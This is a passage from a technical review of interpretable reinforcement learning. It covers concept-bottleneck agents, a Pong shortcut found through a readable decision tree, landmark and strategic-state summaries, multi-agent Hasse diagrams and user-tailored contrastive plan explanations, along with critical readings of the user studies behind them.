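Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, Pong, Boxing, MiniGrid (where an agent fetches a key and opens a door) and a diabetes simulator in which the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. They ran each test with six random seeds and kept a quarter of the concepts in each bank. They compared DRS with three simpler methods. One picked concepts at random, another picked concepts that were true about half the time, and a "greedy" one picked those that left the least variation in action values. The table shows by how much DRS outperformed the best of these methods.

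| Task | Perfect detectors | Imperfect detectors, half the concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | not ahead | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

With imperfect detectors and no corrections, DRS and DRS-log were at least 58% ahead in CartPole, and Raman and colleagues rate both as optimal or near-optimal in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing. They do not explain why DRS did poorly in Pong with perfect detectors.

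The percentages depend on where the reward scale starts. For glucose, Raman and colleagues set the scale from −20 to 40, based on how their policies performed. An improvement from −10 to 0 is a 100% gain on that scale, but it would be 33% if the scale started at −40. The appendix also reports a 131% lead for ten concepts in the glucose task, apparently the same setting for which the main text reports 44%.

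The reason DRS did well is easier to see in MiniGrid, where an agent must use the direction it is facing to decide whether to turn or move forward. On average, DRS kept three of the four concepts for that direction, while the greedy and half-the-time methods kept none.

Choosing concepts well did not make up for having too few of them or for unreliable detectors. In CartPole, no policy with two concepts scored above 38 out of 100, and none with 85% accurate detectors scored above 43. A policy with three concepts and 95% accurate detectors reached 77. In MiniGrid, better detectors mostly sped up training, while additional concepts raised the agent's final reward.

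Raman and colleagues also compared DRS with people's choices on a standard set of bird photographs, for which most researchers use 112 of the 312 available concepts. DRS selected the same 112, but so did the method that selects concepts that are true about half the time. The match is therefore weak evidence for the idea of decision relevance.

### Correcting concepts while the agent runs

The corrections in the table were simulated by a program that chose half of the kept concepts at random and gave the agent the true answers for them at every step. In every environment except CartPole, Raman and colleagues had also cut training short, which left more errors to correct.

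DRS earned the most reward in all four tasks. In CartPole, it earned 40% more than the alternatives, but little of that lead came from the corrections. Correcting half the concepts raised its own reward by only 7%, while correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. DRS-log sometimes did worse once the program made corrections, because it had selected its concepts to cope with errors that the corrections removed.

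Raman and colleagues also prove that a selection with a lower ε keeps a higher average reward at every level of correction. They assume that a lower ε never comes with a lower average reward when the detectors are perfect, but the robot's table is a counterexample to this assumption.

An earlier method, *LICORICE* (2024), also used simulated corrections. In three of its four tasks, the test randomly changed each concept with 20% probability. This greatly reduced the reward, which recovered as the simulation corrected more concepts.

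People correct concepts much less reliably than these programs do. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 participants to classify either emails or photographs of sparrows. Some of them saw a model's answer along with six concepts, such as "striped chest", and could change any concept to see whether the answer changed. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts, but also 5% of the correct ones.

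If people left all such changes in place, a detector with 85% accuracy would improve only to 85.7%, and one with 95% accuracy would fall to about 92%. A program that corrects half the concepts would raise the first detector's average accuracy to 92.5%. Some participants were probably just experimenting, so this calculation may overstate how careless they were.

The sparrow participants still benefited. They classified 73% of the birds correctly without help, 79% when they saw only the model's answer and 83% when they could also change the concepts. About a third of this last group never changed a concept, and the rest averaged 86%. Those who made changes may have been more careful to begin with, although in the email task they did no better than the others. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation, but the participants were also more familiar with emails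 than with sparrows, so we cannot tell from the study which difference mattered.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, came closer to testing step-by-step decisions when they had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Players made better moves when they saw concepts such as the value of the dealer's first card, but being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further. In a second study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology made 93 changes to the concepts while diagnosing skin conditions, and only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not rely on the concepts that people thought important.

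### What a reader can follow

Nobody could trace by hand the decisions of the concept-based agents that Raman and colleagues tested, although they describe such agents as interpretable. A neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 units each in CartPole and 256 each in Pong, turns the concepts into an action. When the detectors work from images, this network receives unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so "barely yes" and "definitely yes" can lead to different actions. A person who sees the same list of answers twice cannot be sure that the agent will act the same way both times. The extra information in the scores may also help explain why DRS did well in Pong with imperfect detectors after doing poorly with perfect ones.

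The paper does not test with people whether its policies are readable. It relies on the limit k to keep them readable, but a quarter of the Pong bank is 57 concepts. Studies with people in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found an upper limit of 32 concepts.

*State2Explanation* (2023) provides better evidence for brevity. It tested whether people played a game better after an expert agent had explained its moves. In Connect 4, explanations that used concepts ("it provides center dominance") helped more than the agent's estimates of each move's value. In Lunar Lander, concept-based explanations helped only after the researchers had removed the concepts that did not matter at that moment and combined repeated explanations into one. The study did not test whether people could predict the agent.

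The wording of the concepts is another obstacle. Raman and colleagues create most of them by dividing a measurement at fixed points, as in "ball velocity below −1". In Pong, the velocity is the change in position between two frames, limited to a fixed range and rescaled, so a player cannot judge by eye whether it is below −1. A player is more likely to think "the ball is coming at me fast", and what counts as fast depends on how far away the paddle is.

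*GRAIL* (2026) addresses a similar problem with relations. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, "left of" depends only on horizontal position, while other games may need a stricter meaning. The method starts with a language model's version of "left of" and adjusts it during training, partly to increase reward. The adjusted concept may no longer mean what the reader thinks it means.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree over everyday concepts, instead of a network, to choose actions. A robot arm scores concepts in the scene, such as "bread inside microwave", from 0 to 1, then follows the tree, which is at most seven levels deep, to choose its next skill. The table shows the average share of each task the robot completed before its first wrong choice. Both methods receive the same concepts from the current and previous steps.

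| Task | Decision tree | Weighted sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% |
| Heating bread | 85% | 80% |
| Serving cola | 95% | 87% |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% |

In one case, the robot chose to open the microwave door instead of closing it, even though the bread was already inside. The tree showed that this happened because the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the cutoff of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set the score to 1, the robot made the right choice. A person could easily make the same correction, because anyone can see where the bread is. But the researchers chose this single example themselves, and they did not test the method on other people.

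The concept labels used to train this robot came from a model that processes images and language. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) warns that such labels can be erratic and that models trained on them can learn concepts that do not match their names.

### A hidden fault in Pong

The best-known fault in a concept-based agent appeared in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which make decisions in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. The third is a decision tree, which VIPER extracts from a trained network. SCoBots matched or beat ordinary deep learning agents on all nine Atari games tested.

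When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while agents with a neural network in the third stage did clearly worse in only one. A network can work out the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time cannot easily do so.

When Delfosse and colleagues read the Pong tree, they saw that the agent mostly ignored the ball and moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and ordinary agents dropped to the level of random play. Heat maps of the ordinary agents' attention had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed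 the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which learned to play well with or without a visible opponent.

DRS would probably not have caught this fault. In recorded games, concepts about the opponent's height separate almost the same states as concepts about the ball's height, so both look relevant to the decision. The concept bank Raman and colleagues used for Pong includes the opponent's position and speed. A person has to know which of the two heights the agent should not rely on.

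Readable concepts did not remove every such shortcut either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, such as a version of Freeway in which the cars don't move. SCoBots' performance dropped the least of any agent type, but it still fell by 20% overall. The 128 people in the study adapted much better.

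The people who found and fixed the Pong fault had built the agent themselves. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students did a similar job, marking the concepts they thought a model should not use. But those models classified images rather than acting step by step.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked people to find a fault in an agent that acts step by step, though the agent was not concept-based. Eight participants used a tool called ASQ-IT to describe a situation and watch videos of the agent in it. All eight worked out what triggered the fault, six of them as soon as they queried the right situation. Participants who watched selected highlights instead were less active, more frustrated and less confident.

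## Summaries by subgoal and by task order

Readable concepts help a person follow one decision, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions before it finishes a task. Temporal abstraction shortens the description of the agent's behavior by listing milestones, such as "the robot has the parcel", instead of every action. The reader can see where the agent is heading, but not its next move. How far the reader can trust this overview depends on how the method chooses the milestones.

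### Facts that every successful run makes true

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) uses landmarks, an idea from classical planning. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point on every route from the start to the goal. In the paper's main example, a digital assistant has planned a trip from its user's home to a flight. The full policy has branches for many possible delays, which few travellers would want to read. The summary has five milestones: station 1, the airport shuttle station, the airport, gate 10 and boarding the plane. The traveller can then ask about an alternative (a foil) in the same terms, such as avoiding the shuttle station.

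Some landmarks belong to the task and others only to the policy. Suppose an east and a west corridor both connect the office to the mail room. Every robot has to pick up the parcel, so "has the parcel" is a landmark of the task. If this robot always goes east, "in the east corridor" is a landmark of its policy, although another robot could go west. If it picks whichever corridor is less crowded, neither corridor alone is a landmark. "In the east or the west corridor" is still one, but it isn't very informative. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that landmarks with enough "or"s can describe a whole policy, but they use only single facts because such a summary could be as long as the policy itself.

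To find the landmarks, their program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem.

1. It lists every state that the agent can reach under its policy.
2. For each state, it creates one action, whose preconditions are all the facts that are true there.
3. The action's effects are all the new facts that any possible outcome could make true. If "forward" can lead either to the corridor or to a collision, the action adds both.
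4. No action ever makes a fact false again.
5. An existing landmark finder then picks out the facts that every plan for this problem needs.

The simpler problem allows every successful run of the policy and some impossible ones. A fact that all of its plans require must therefore come up in every real success, so each landmark the program finds is genuine. However, the program can miss landmarks that only the impossible runs avoid. It would find them all with a larger version of the problem that has a separate action for each outcome, but Sreedharan and colleagues did not need a complete list for their tests.

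A list of single facts also shows each fact only once. The delivery robot that starts in the office with empty hands has four landmarks: "in the corridor", "in the mail room", "has the parcel" and "parcel delivered". It passes through the corridor again on the way back, but the list leaves this out because "in the corridor" has already been true. A colleague who hopes to meet the robot and take the parcel would need the list to include the combined fact "in the corridor with the parcel".

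Sreedharan and colleagues counted landmarks in four standard planning domains. The table gives the average for each domain over four or five problems, excluding facts that were true at the start or part of the goal.

| Domain | Task landmarks | Policy landmarks | States the policy can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
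| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |

In Triangle Tireworld, the possible routes to the goal share no intermediate fact, so only the policy's own landmarks provide a summary. In Exploding Blocksworld, where putting down a block can cause an explosion, the landmarks for one policy with 362 reachable states also showed the order in which the policy achieves the five parts of its goal.

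Landmarks describe only the runs that reach the goal. Some of the domains had dead ends, and Sreedharan and colleagues did not require the policies to avoid them. A policy that succeeds one time in ten could therefore have the same landmarks as one that always succeeds. Landmarks also leave out anything that happens on only some runs, such as a detour past a stairwell on one delivery in fifty. These omissions are acceptable for a traveller who wants to know the stages of a trip, but not for a building manager deciding whether a robot is safe.

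Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people think of landmarks as subgoals. They gave 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a description of a policy for either an airport trip or a package delivery, and asked each worker to choose four of 13 facts for a summary. They excluded everyone who answered a factual question about the policy incorrectly. The remaining 41 people made 164 choices, of which 125 (76%) were landmarks. Random choices would have given 38% for the delivery, where five of the facts were landmarks, and 46% for the trip, where six were. People's idea of a subgoal is therefore fairly close to the formal definition of a landmark. The study did not test whether a list of landmarks helps people predict what the agent will do.

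Someone who wants more detail can choose two milestones and have the program find landmarks between them. If a task has almost no randomness, the first list may already be too long, because all runs are nearly the same and almost every fact along the way is a landmark of the policy. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task's landmarks instead in such cases. They also point out that an engineer may want to see a planetary rover's fuel levels while a geologist cares about its rock samples. Tailoring the summary to either reader would require removing some facts from the states first.

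### States that many routes pass through

An agent that plays a game from images has no list of named facts, so *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) looks for whole states that the agent tends to pass through. Its method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), needs only the probability of moving from one state to another under the policy.

SSX first finds the most probable path between every pair of states. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each step has a length of −log(probability), the shortest path is also the most probable. SSX then groups states connected by likely paths. It also favours placing a state in a group if many of the group's outgoing paths pass through that state.

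Finally, SSX picks the strategic states g₁, g₂, … of each group Φ by maximising

Σ C(g, Φ) − λ × (total closeness of the chosen states to one another).

C(g, Φ) is the number of most likely paths that start in another state of the group, pass through g and end outside the group. The closeness term penalizes choosing two neighbouring states that serve the same purpose, and λ sets its weight. SSX adds one state at a time and stops when another would improve the total only slightly (by less than 10% in the experiments). In the group that contains the goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

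Suppose a room has three squares in a row (back, middle and door), and the agent's route continues over three more squares outside. Six paths lead out through the door, one from each of the other two squares to each of the three outside. Only the three paths that start at the back pass through the middle, and no path from another square passes through the back. The door therefore scores 6, the middle 3 and the back 0, so SSX picks the door.

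In a game with four connected rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. When one of a room's two doors led directly to the room with the goal, SSX ranked that door higher. Luss and colleagues also coloured the same map by action, as a decision tree from VIPER would. The squares where the agent goes right lay in scattered patches with no obvious description. The map coloured by action is better for predicting the next step, while the doors make it easier to see where the agent is going.

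A strategic state comes with a weaker guarantee than a landmark, because it lies on many likely paths but the agent may reach its goal without passing through it. The reader also sees a picture instead of a named fact and has to work out which part matters. In a game where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, Luss and colleagues interpret one strategic state as looking for the key and another as having it. When the door is already unlocked, the corresponding states show the agent facing the door and then beyond it.

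For large games, SSX considers only states within a few moves of the current one, usually six or eight. The milestones therefore depend on where the explanation starts and how many moves ahead it covers. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a longer version of the paper, tests this on a Pac-Man board of ten by seven squares. Removing three random pieces of food moved Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by an average of 0.63 squares. Looking six moves ahead instead of three moved it by 1.14 squares. The ghost's position changed more because the ghost moves at random. Readers should therefore not attach much meaning to the exact positions in the picture.

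The longer version also explains why SSX does not pick the states where the choice of action matters most. Luss and colleagues tried this, measuring how much the choice matters by the difference between the best and worst action values. One of their agents ate food and lost reward for eating a special pill, so the measure picked moments when a wrong move would mean eating the pill. Someone who read those moments as subgoals would think the agent was heading for the pill, when it should avoid it.

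### Guessing what an agent wants

Luss and colleagues tested whether people could use strategic states to tell apart two Pac-Man policies, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Each participant answered 20 questions, ten with strategic states and ten with rules from a VIPER tree. For each question, they said which policy the explanation described or chose "Unclear". The researchers made the rules easier to read by adding boards that showed where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be. They received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five that were probably duplicates.

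Participants identified the correct policy significantly more often with strategic-state explanations than with tree explanations (p = 0.01). They chose "Unclear" for fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations and more than 25% of the tree explanations. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from a reluctance to guess, because "Unclear" was never the right answer and guessing between the two policies would have been right about half the time. Participants also rated the strategic states as more complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable.

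The test measured whether people could recognise which of two known objectives an agent was pursuing. They did not have to predict an action or work out an unfamiliar objective. The comparison therefore favours milestones, which are designed to show objectives, over a tree, which is meant to show the agent's action in each state. The result supports using milestones to explain what an agent is trying to achieve, but not to predict its next action.

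A smaller study found no clear benefit. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, compressed game images into short lists of numbers, grouped images close in both content and time, and showed one typical image per group. Nine people without expertise in reinforcement learning watched an animation of an agent and had to find the matching behaviour among six candidates. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the summaries and full animations in any of the five Atari games. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or loss.

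### A diagram for a team without a shared clock

Summaries of a team also have to show which agents work together and the order in which tasks are completed. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for teams with a central controller. The method finds the most probable sequence of joint states and draws a chart of completed tasks, with a row for each agent. When agents complete a task together, it appears in the same column in each of their rows.

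In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Boggess, Kraus and Feng turn to teams whose members act separately. Each robot follows its own policy, sees only nearby squares and records only its own actions and rewards. The robots have no common clock, so the records show the order of each robot's tasks but often not whether one robot's task was finished before another's. Joint tasks are an exception because all the robots involved complete them at the same moment.

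Boggess and colleagues combine the records in a Hasse diagram, which has arrows between tasks whose order is known and leaves the others unordered. Suppose three robots return these lists after a rescue mission:

- Robot 1: clear the rubble, rescue the victim
- Robot 2: clear the rubble, put out the fire, rescue the victim
- Robot 3: check the stairs, rescue the victim

The algorithm begins with an empty start node and adds one robot at a time.

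1. Robot 1's list creates the nodes "rubble" and "victim", with arrows from the start to "rubble" and from "rubble" to "victim".
2. For robot 2, "rubble" already exists, so the algorithm adds the robot's number to that node. It creates "fire" with an arrow from "rubble", then adds robot 2 to "victim" with an arrow from "fire".
3. For robot 3, it creates "stairs" with an arrow from the start, then adds robot 3 to "victim" with an arrow from "stairs".
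4. It deletes every arrow that another path makes redundant. Here it removes the one from "rubble" to "victim", because the path through "fire" already gives that order.

The finished diagram has two branches that meet at the end:

start → rubble (1, 2) → fire (2) → victim (1, 2, 3)

start → stairs (3) → victim (1, 2, 3)

A reader can see that robots 1 and 2 cleared the rubble together and that all three rescued the victim last. Robot 3 checked the stairs before the rescue, but it could have done so before the rubble, between the rubble and the fire, or after the fire.

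Boggess and colleagues prove that such a diagram is correct and complete for the episode it describes. It is correct if no path contradicts the order in any robot's list. It is complete if, for every robot, some path contains the robot's whole list, ignoring tasks that robot did not take part in. For robot 1, the upper branch gives "rubble, victim", which matches its list. The diagram is complete because the algorithm draws an arrow for every pair of consecutive tasks and deletes an arrow only if another path preserves the same order.

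The guarantee depends on each task having its own name. If a warehouse robot fetched a box, charged, and then fetched another box, and both fetches were named "fetch", the algorithm would draw arrows from "fetch" to "charge" and back. The diagram would then contain a loop and no longer show an order. The designer has to give the two fetches different names, such as "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2".

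### One episode or a hundred

The robots' choices are partly random, so a diagram that is correct for one mission may be wrong for the next. Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In their largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so choosing the most frequent would have meant choosing at random. The researchers note that the diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can show the tasks assigned to different robots or done in a different order.

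The diagrams were compared with a set of policy graphs, one per agent, adapted from CAPS. The graphs show every task sequence that occurred in the 100 episodes. The table gives the number of nodes in the largest version of each domain.

| Domain | Agents | Tasks | One Hasse diagram | One graph per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
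| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Opening doors for one another | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

The diagrams are much easier to take in, but each covers one episode, while the graphs cover 100. A diagram's size follows from its design, which has one node per task plus the start. Showing all 100 search-and-rescue episodes would take 100 diagrams with 800 nodes in total, more than the 534 in the graphs. The diagrams save space by leaving out the variation between episodes. A report on a finished mission doesn't need that information, but readers of a forecast can use it to judge how much to rely on the plan shown.

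Boggess and colleagues used several episodes in their first user study. They showed participants the three most frequent plans with their frequencies and marked the most likely one in red. Participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules in words, rather than the diagrams themselves. For comparison, they also saw policy graphs side by side, with each agent's most likely sequence highlighted.

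Each of the 20 participants answered six questions with each method. The questions asked whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to, and whether one task always had to come before another. Participants got an average of 4.25 questions right with the new summaries (71%) and 3.1 with the graphs (52%). Response times were similar. Because the two displays differed in format as well as content, the study does not show how much of the gain came from the Hasse diagrams' structure and how much from the table and written rules.

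Participants rated the two methods much the same, even though the researchers had already told them their scores. The new summaries did significantly better on only one of seven ratings, completeness (p = 0.04). If the ratings were independent and the methods equally good, at least one of the seven would reach that level by chance about a quarter of the time. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the graphs because flowcharts were familiar. A designer who relied on ratings alone would have missed a large difference in what people understood.

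### Likely plans that do not fit together

The graphs in that study could also mislead a careful reader. Each highlighted sequence was the most likely one for a single agent, but the most likely sequences for different agents may not occur together. Suppose two robots start a mission in one of four ways.

| Robot 1 starts with | Robot 2 starts with | Share of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Victim | 30% |
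| Fire | Stairs | 20% |
| Victim | Fire | 25% |
| Stairs | Fire | 25% |

Robots 1 and 2 each go to the fire in 50% of missions, more often than anywhere else, but they never go there together. In 55% of missions, one of them goes straight to the victim. Two separate graphs would highlight "fire" for both robots. Both graphs would be accurate, but an operator who read them as a plan for the team would conclude that both robots will fight the fire and nobody will go to the victim.

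A summary of joint plans avoids this error by counting combinations of the robots' tasks. Its top plan here would be "robot 1 to the fire, robot 2 to the victim". The robots follow a different plan in 70% of missions, so the summary should also show how often each plan occurs. Showing the top three plans would cover 80% of missions.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also summarises what a team does together. Its program divides an episode into time intervals, keeps the actions that a chosen minimum number of agents perform in each, and merges repetitions. The team won 93.2% of games when controlled by the summary, against 93.7% under the original policy. This shows that little value was lost, but not that the summary predicts every agent's actions. If the minimum is two agents, for example, the summary omits a scout working alone. An operator who needs to know where the scout is would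 have to lower the minimum and accept a longer summary.

### Questions with an uncertain answer

Boggess and colleagues also answer questions about when agents do a task, why they do not do it in a certain situation, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, their program collects the diagrams in which the agents completed the task and checks which other tasks have a known order relative to it. It then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying true-or-false formulas, to find a short condition that distinguishes the points where the task happens from those where it doesn't. Hayes and Shah used the same algorithm for single robots, but Boggess and colleagues also use the word "may" in the answer for tasks whose order is unknown.

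In the rescue example, someone might ask when robot 2 puts out the fire. In the diagram, clearing the rubble comes before putting out the fire, and checking the stairs has no known order relative to the fire. The answer could be that the rubble must be cleared first and the stairs may need to be checked first. If someone asked "What happens after the rubble?", the program would list putting out the fire as certain, because it follows directly, and checking the stairs as possible.

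For a "why not" question, the program compares the situation the user describes with the successful cases and reports what is missing. If only task A is complete and the user asks why agents 2 and 4 do not do task C, the answer might be that task B may need to be completed first. The answer can include only conditions that appear in the recorded episodes.

"May" means only that the records do not establish the order. The stairs might have nothing to do with the fire, and a reader could waste time having them checked. Even "must" does not prove that a task is required. If robot 2 always clears the rubble first because the rubble is close to the starting point, the program will present this as a requirement, although the robot might be able to fight the fire without clearing it.

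The answers exclude fewer possibilities when the agents work more independently. In search and rescue, an answer to a "when" question contained 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, compared with 54 when the researchers explained each agent separately and merged the results. In the warehouse, the answer contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, which accurately reflects the records but is almost useless to a person.

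The second user study had 21 participants and a mission with four robots and four tasks. For each of the three question types, participants answered two questions with the new explanations and two with merged explanations of the individual agents. The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers for all three types. The average gains were two to three times their standard deviation across participants, which is unusually large. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, and the additional "may" conditions did not slow them down.

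However, the questions favoured the new method. One explanation stated that after robot 2 checked the stairs, the robots would rescue the victim and remove an obstacle, and might fight a fire. The question asked participants to select all tasks that *could* follow, so they could copy the answer from the explanation. A "why not" question offered "Maybe" as an answer, but the merged explanations never listed anything as uncertain. The study shows that people can read and use "may" conditions correctly. It is weaker evidence that they could predict the team's behaviour in situations the explanation does not cover.

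The team summaries by Boggess and colleagues list only completed tasks, so they leave out failed attempts. A robot that spends ten minutes on a blocked door before another robot opens it may not appear in the diagram. *DiLLS* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, found that developers diagnosing failures needed to see related actions together, including those that made up for an earlier failure. It therefore proposes summaries at several levels, so a developer can start with an overview and open the details of one subtask.

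## Matching a plan's explanation to what the user already knows

A list of landmarks is the same for every reader, but two people can need different answers to the same question. Suppose a rover on Mars returns to its base before driving to a vantage point to observe a sandstorm, and someone asks why. It has to drop off its samples first, and its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) suggest that a mission operator may find the first reason easier to understand, while an engineer may get more from the second.

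*Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (2018) introduced Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling (HELM), which treats the user's understanding of a task as the planner's own model with some fluents (true-or-false facts) missing. When the user asks about a foil, the plan they expected instead, HELM looks for the fewest missing fluents needed to show why the foil would fail.

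### From full detail to the most naive view

A program simplifies the planner's model by deleting a fluent from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. For example, the rover can sample a rock only if it is at the site, its store is empty and its battery is above 75%. Deleting the battery fluent means the action requires only that the rover be at the site with an empty store.

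The resulting models form a lattice, where each link represents deleting one fluent. The planner's full model is at the bottom, and the models that represent the most naive users are at the top. The designer lists the fluents that a user might not know. The 2021 rover example has five: battery above 25%, above 50% and above 75%, store full, and solar panels active. A lattice with every combination of the five would contain 32 models.

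Write M + E for the user's model M with the fluents in the set E restored. Given a set of foils F, HELM has to

minimise cost(E), subject to every foil in F failing in M + E.

The size of an explanation is the number of separate changes it makes to the user's model. Explaining a fluent that appears in the definition of every action therefore takes more changes than explaining one that matters for a single action.

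### One fact about the battery

The rover plans to drive to the lander, recharge there, drive to the sampling site and take a rock sample. The operator asks why it does not drive straight to the site. This alternative, or foil, fails because the battery is not above 75% at the start. HELM's answer gives that fact and the rules that sampling requires a charge above 75% and that a stop at the lander provides it. An engineer who already knows about the battery might instead ask why the rover does not drive straight to the site and charge from its solar cells. The answer is that solar charging requires active panels, and the panels are off.

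HELM has no advance information about which of these people is asking, but it can rule out every model in which the foil would already fail, because nobody with that model would have suggested the foil. The table shows this for a small lattice with two of the five fluents.

| Fluents in the user's model | Drive, sample | Drive, charge from the sun, sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | works | works |
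| Solar panels active | works | fails |
| Battery above 75% | fails | works |
| Both | fails | fails |

Someone who suggests driving and sampling must have one of the models in the first two rows. Their question does not show whether they know about the solar panels, but HELM does not need that information. It uses the simplest remaining model, which has neither fluent, and looks for an explanation that works in that model. Restoring the battery fluent makes the foil fail. The same explanation must also work for a user with a more detailed model, because more fluents can only add requirements. In the published lattice for all five fluents, the foil works in seven models, and HELM has to check only the two simplest.

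Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that uncertainty about the user does not make the explanation longer. The shortest explanation for the simplest remaining models is also the shortest for the user's actual model, provided this model is in the lattice.

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) demonstrates the method on a real robot that puts away groceries. The robot plans to leave a jar of sugar for a person to put on a high shelf. When a naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job alone, the answer is that it cannot reach the shelf. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom, and the answer is that this grip would make the arm collide with the table.

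### What a simpler model can rule out

HELM relies on the fact that deleting a fluent only removes requirements, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simpler one. A plan that fails in the simpler model therefore fails in the full model too. But a plan that works in the simpler model may still fail in reality, as the operator's did.

An explanation can therefore stop at the first model in which the foil fails, since no further detail could make it work. But the operator's improved model is still a poor basis for new plans. An operator who has learned about the battery may well suggest solar charging next and will then need a second explanation. Each explanation rules out more plans without making an earlier one wrong.

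The guarantee also depends on what happens when an agent attempts an impossible action. In the 2018 version of HELM, the attempt does nothing and the plan continues. Suppose a robot with a full gripper tries to close a door that it later has to go through. The door stays open, so the plan works. In a model without the gripper fluent, the door closes and the plan fails, which breaks the guarantee. The 2018 version avoids this by making an action's effects uncertain if the model omits one of its preconditions. In the 2021 version, any plan with an impossible action fails, so deleting fluents is enough to preserve the guarantee.

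The same reasoning covers foils that would work but cost more than the agent's plan. A simplified model gives each action the lowest cost it could have for any values of the missing fluents. If a foil costs more than the agent's plan in that model, it must also cost more in reality. In one block-stacking test, stacking anything on an unsteady block had a high cost, and HELM found that the "unsteady" fluents were enough to explain why the foils cost more.

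### Finding the shortest answer

If the user suggests a single plan that cannot work, one fluent is always enough to refute it. With several foils, finding the explanation with the fewest fluents is a set cover problem, where the aim is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the foils, and each fluent covers the foils it refutes. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given number of fluents is enough is NP-complete, so an exact search can be slow.

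They therefore also offer a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the fluent with the lowest cost per additional foil refuted. This can give a longer answer than necessary. Suppose a user suggests six plans. The battery fluent refutes plans 2 to 5, the store fluent refutes 1 to 3, and the solar fluent refutes 4 to 6. If all three have equal costs, the greedy method starts with the battery and then still needs the other two, although those two would have been enough.

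The article gives an upper bound on the greedy cost of ln k times the lowest possible cost, where k is the largest number of foils that a single fluent refutes. That cannot be right for small k, because ln 2 is about 0.69 and no explanation can cost less than the minimum. The standard factor for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 2.1 when k is 4. Neither bound applies to foils whose only flaw is that they cost too much, because two fluents may matter only together. For example, if driving has a high cost only on slopes that are both steep and wet, explaining just one of these facts refutes no foils.

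The researchers tested HELM on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. They let the program delete half the kinds of fact in each domain and generated the foils automatically. The table gives averages for problems with four foils.

| Domain | Changes if everything is explained | Changes in cheapest explanation | Time | Changes with greedy method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
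| Barman | 91 | 17.2 | 25 s | 18.5 | 10 s |
| Rover | 193 | 10.9 | 204 s | 11.4 | 49 s |
| Satellite | 63 | 43.3 | 19 s | 43.9 | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 154 | 28.6 | 25 s | 30.4 | 12 s |
| Sokoban | 221 | 136.4 | 9 s | 141.9 | 5 s |

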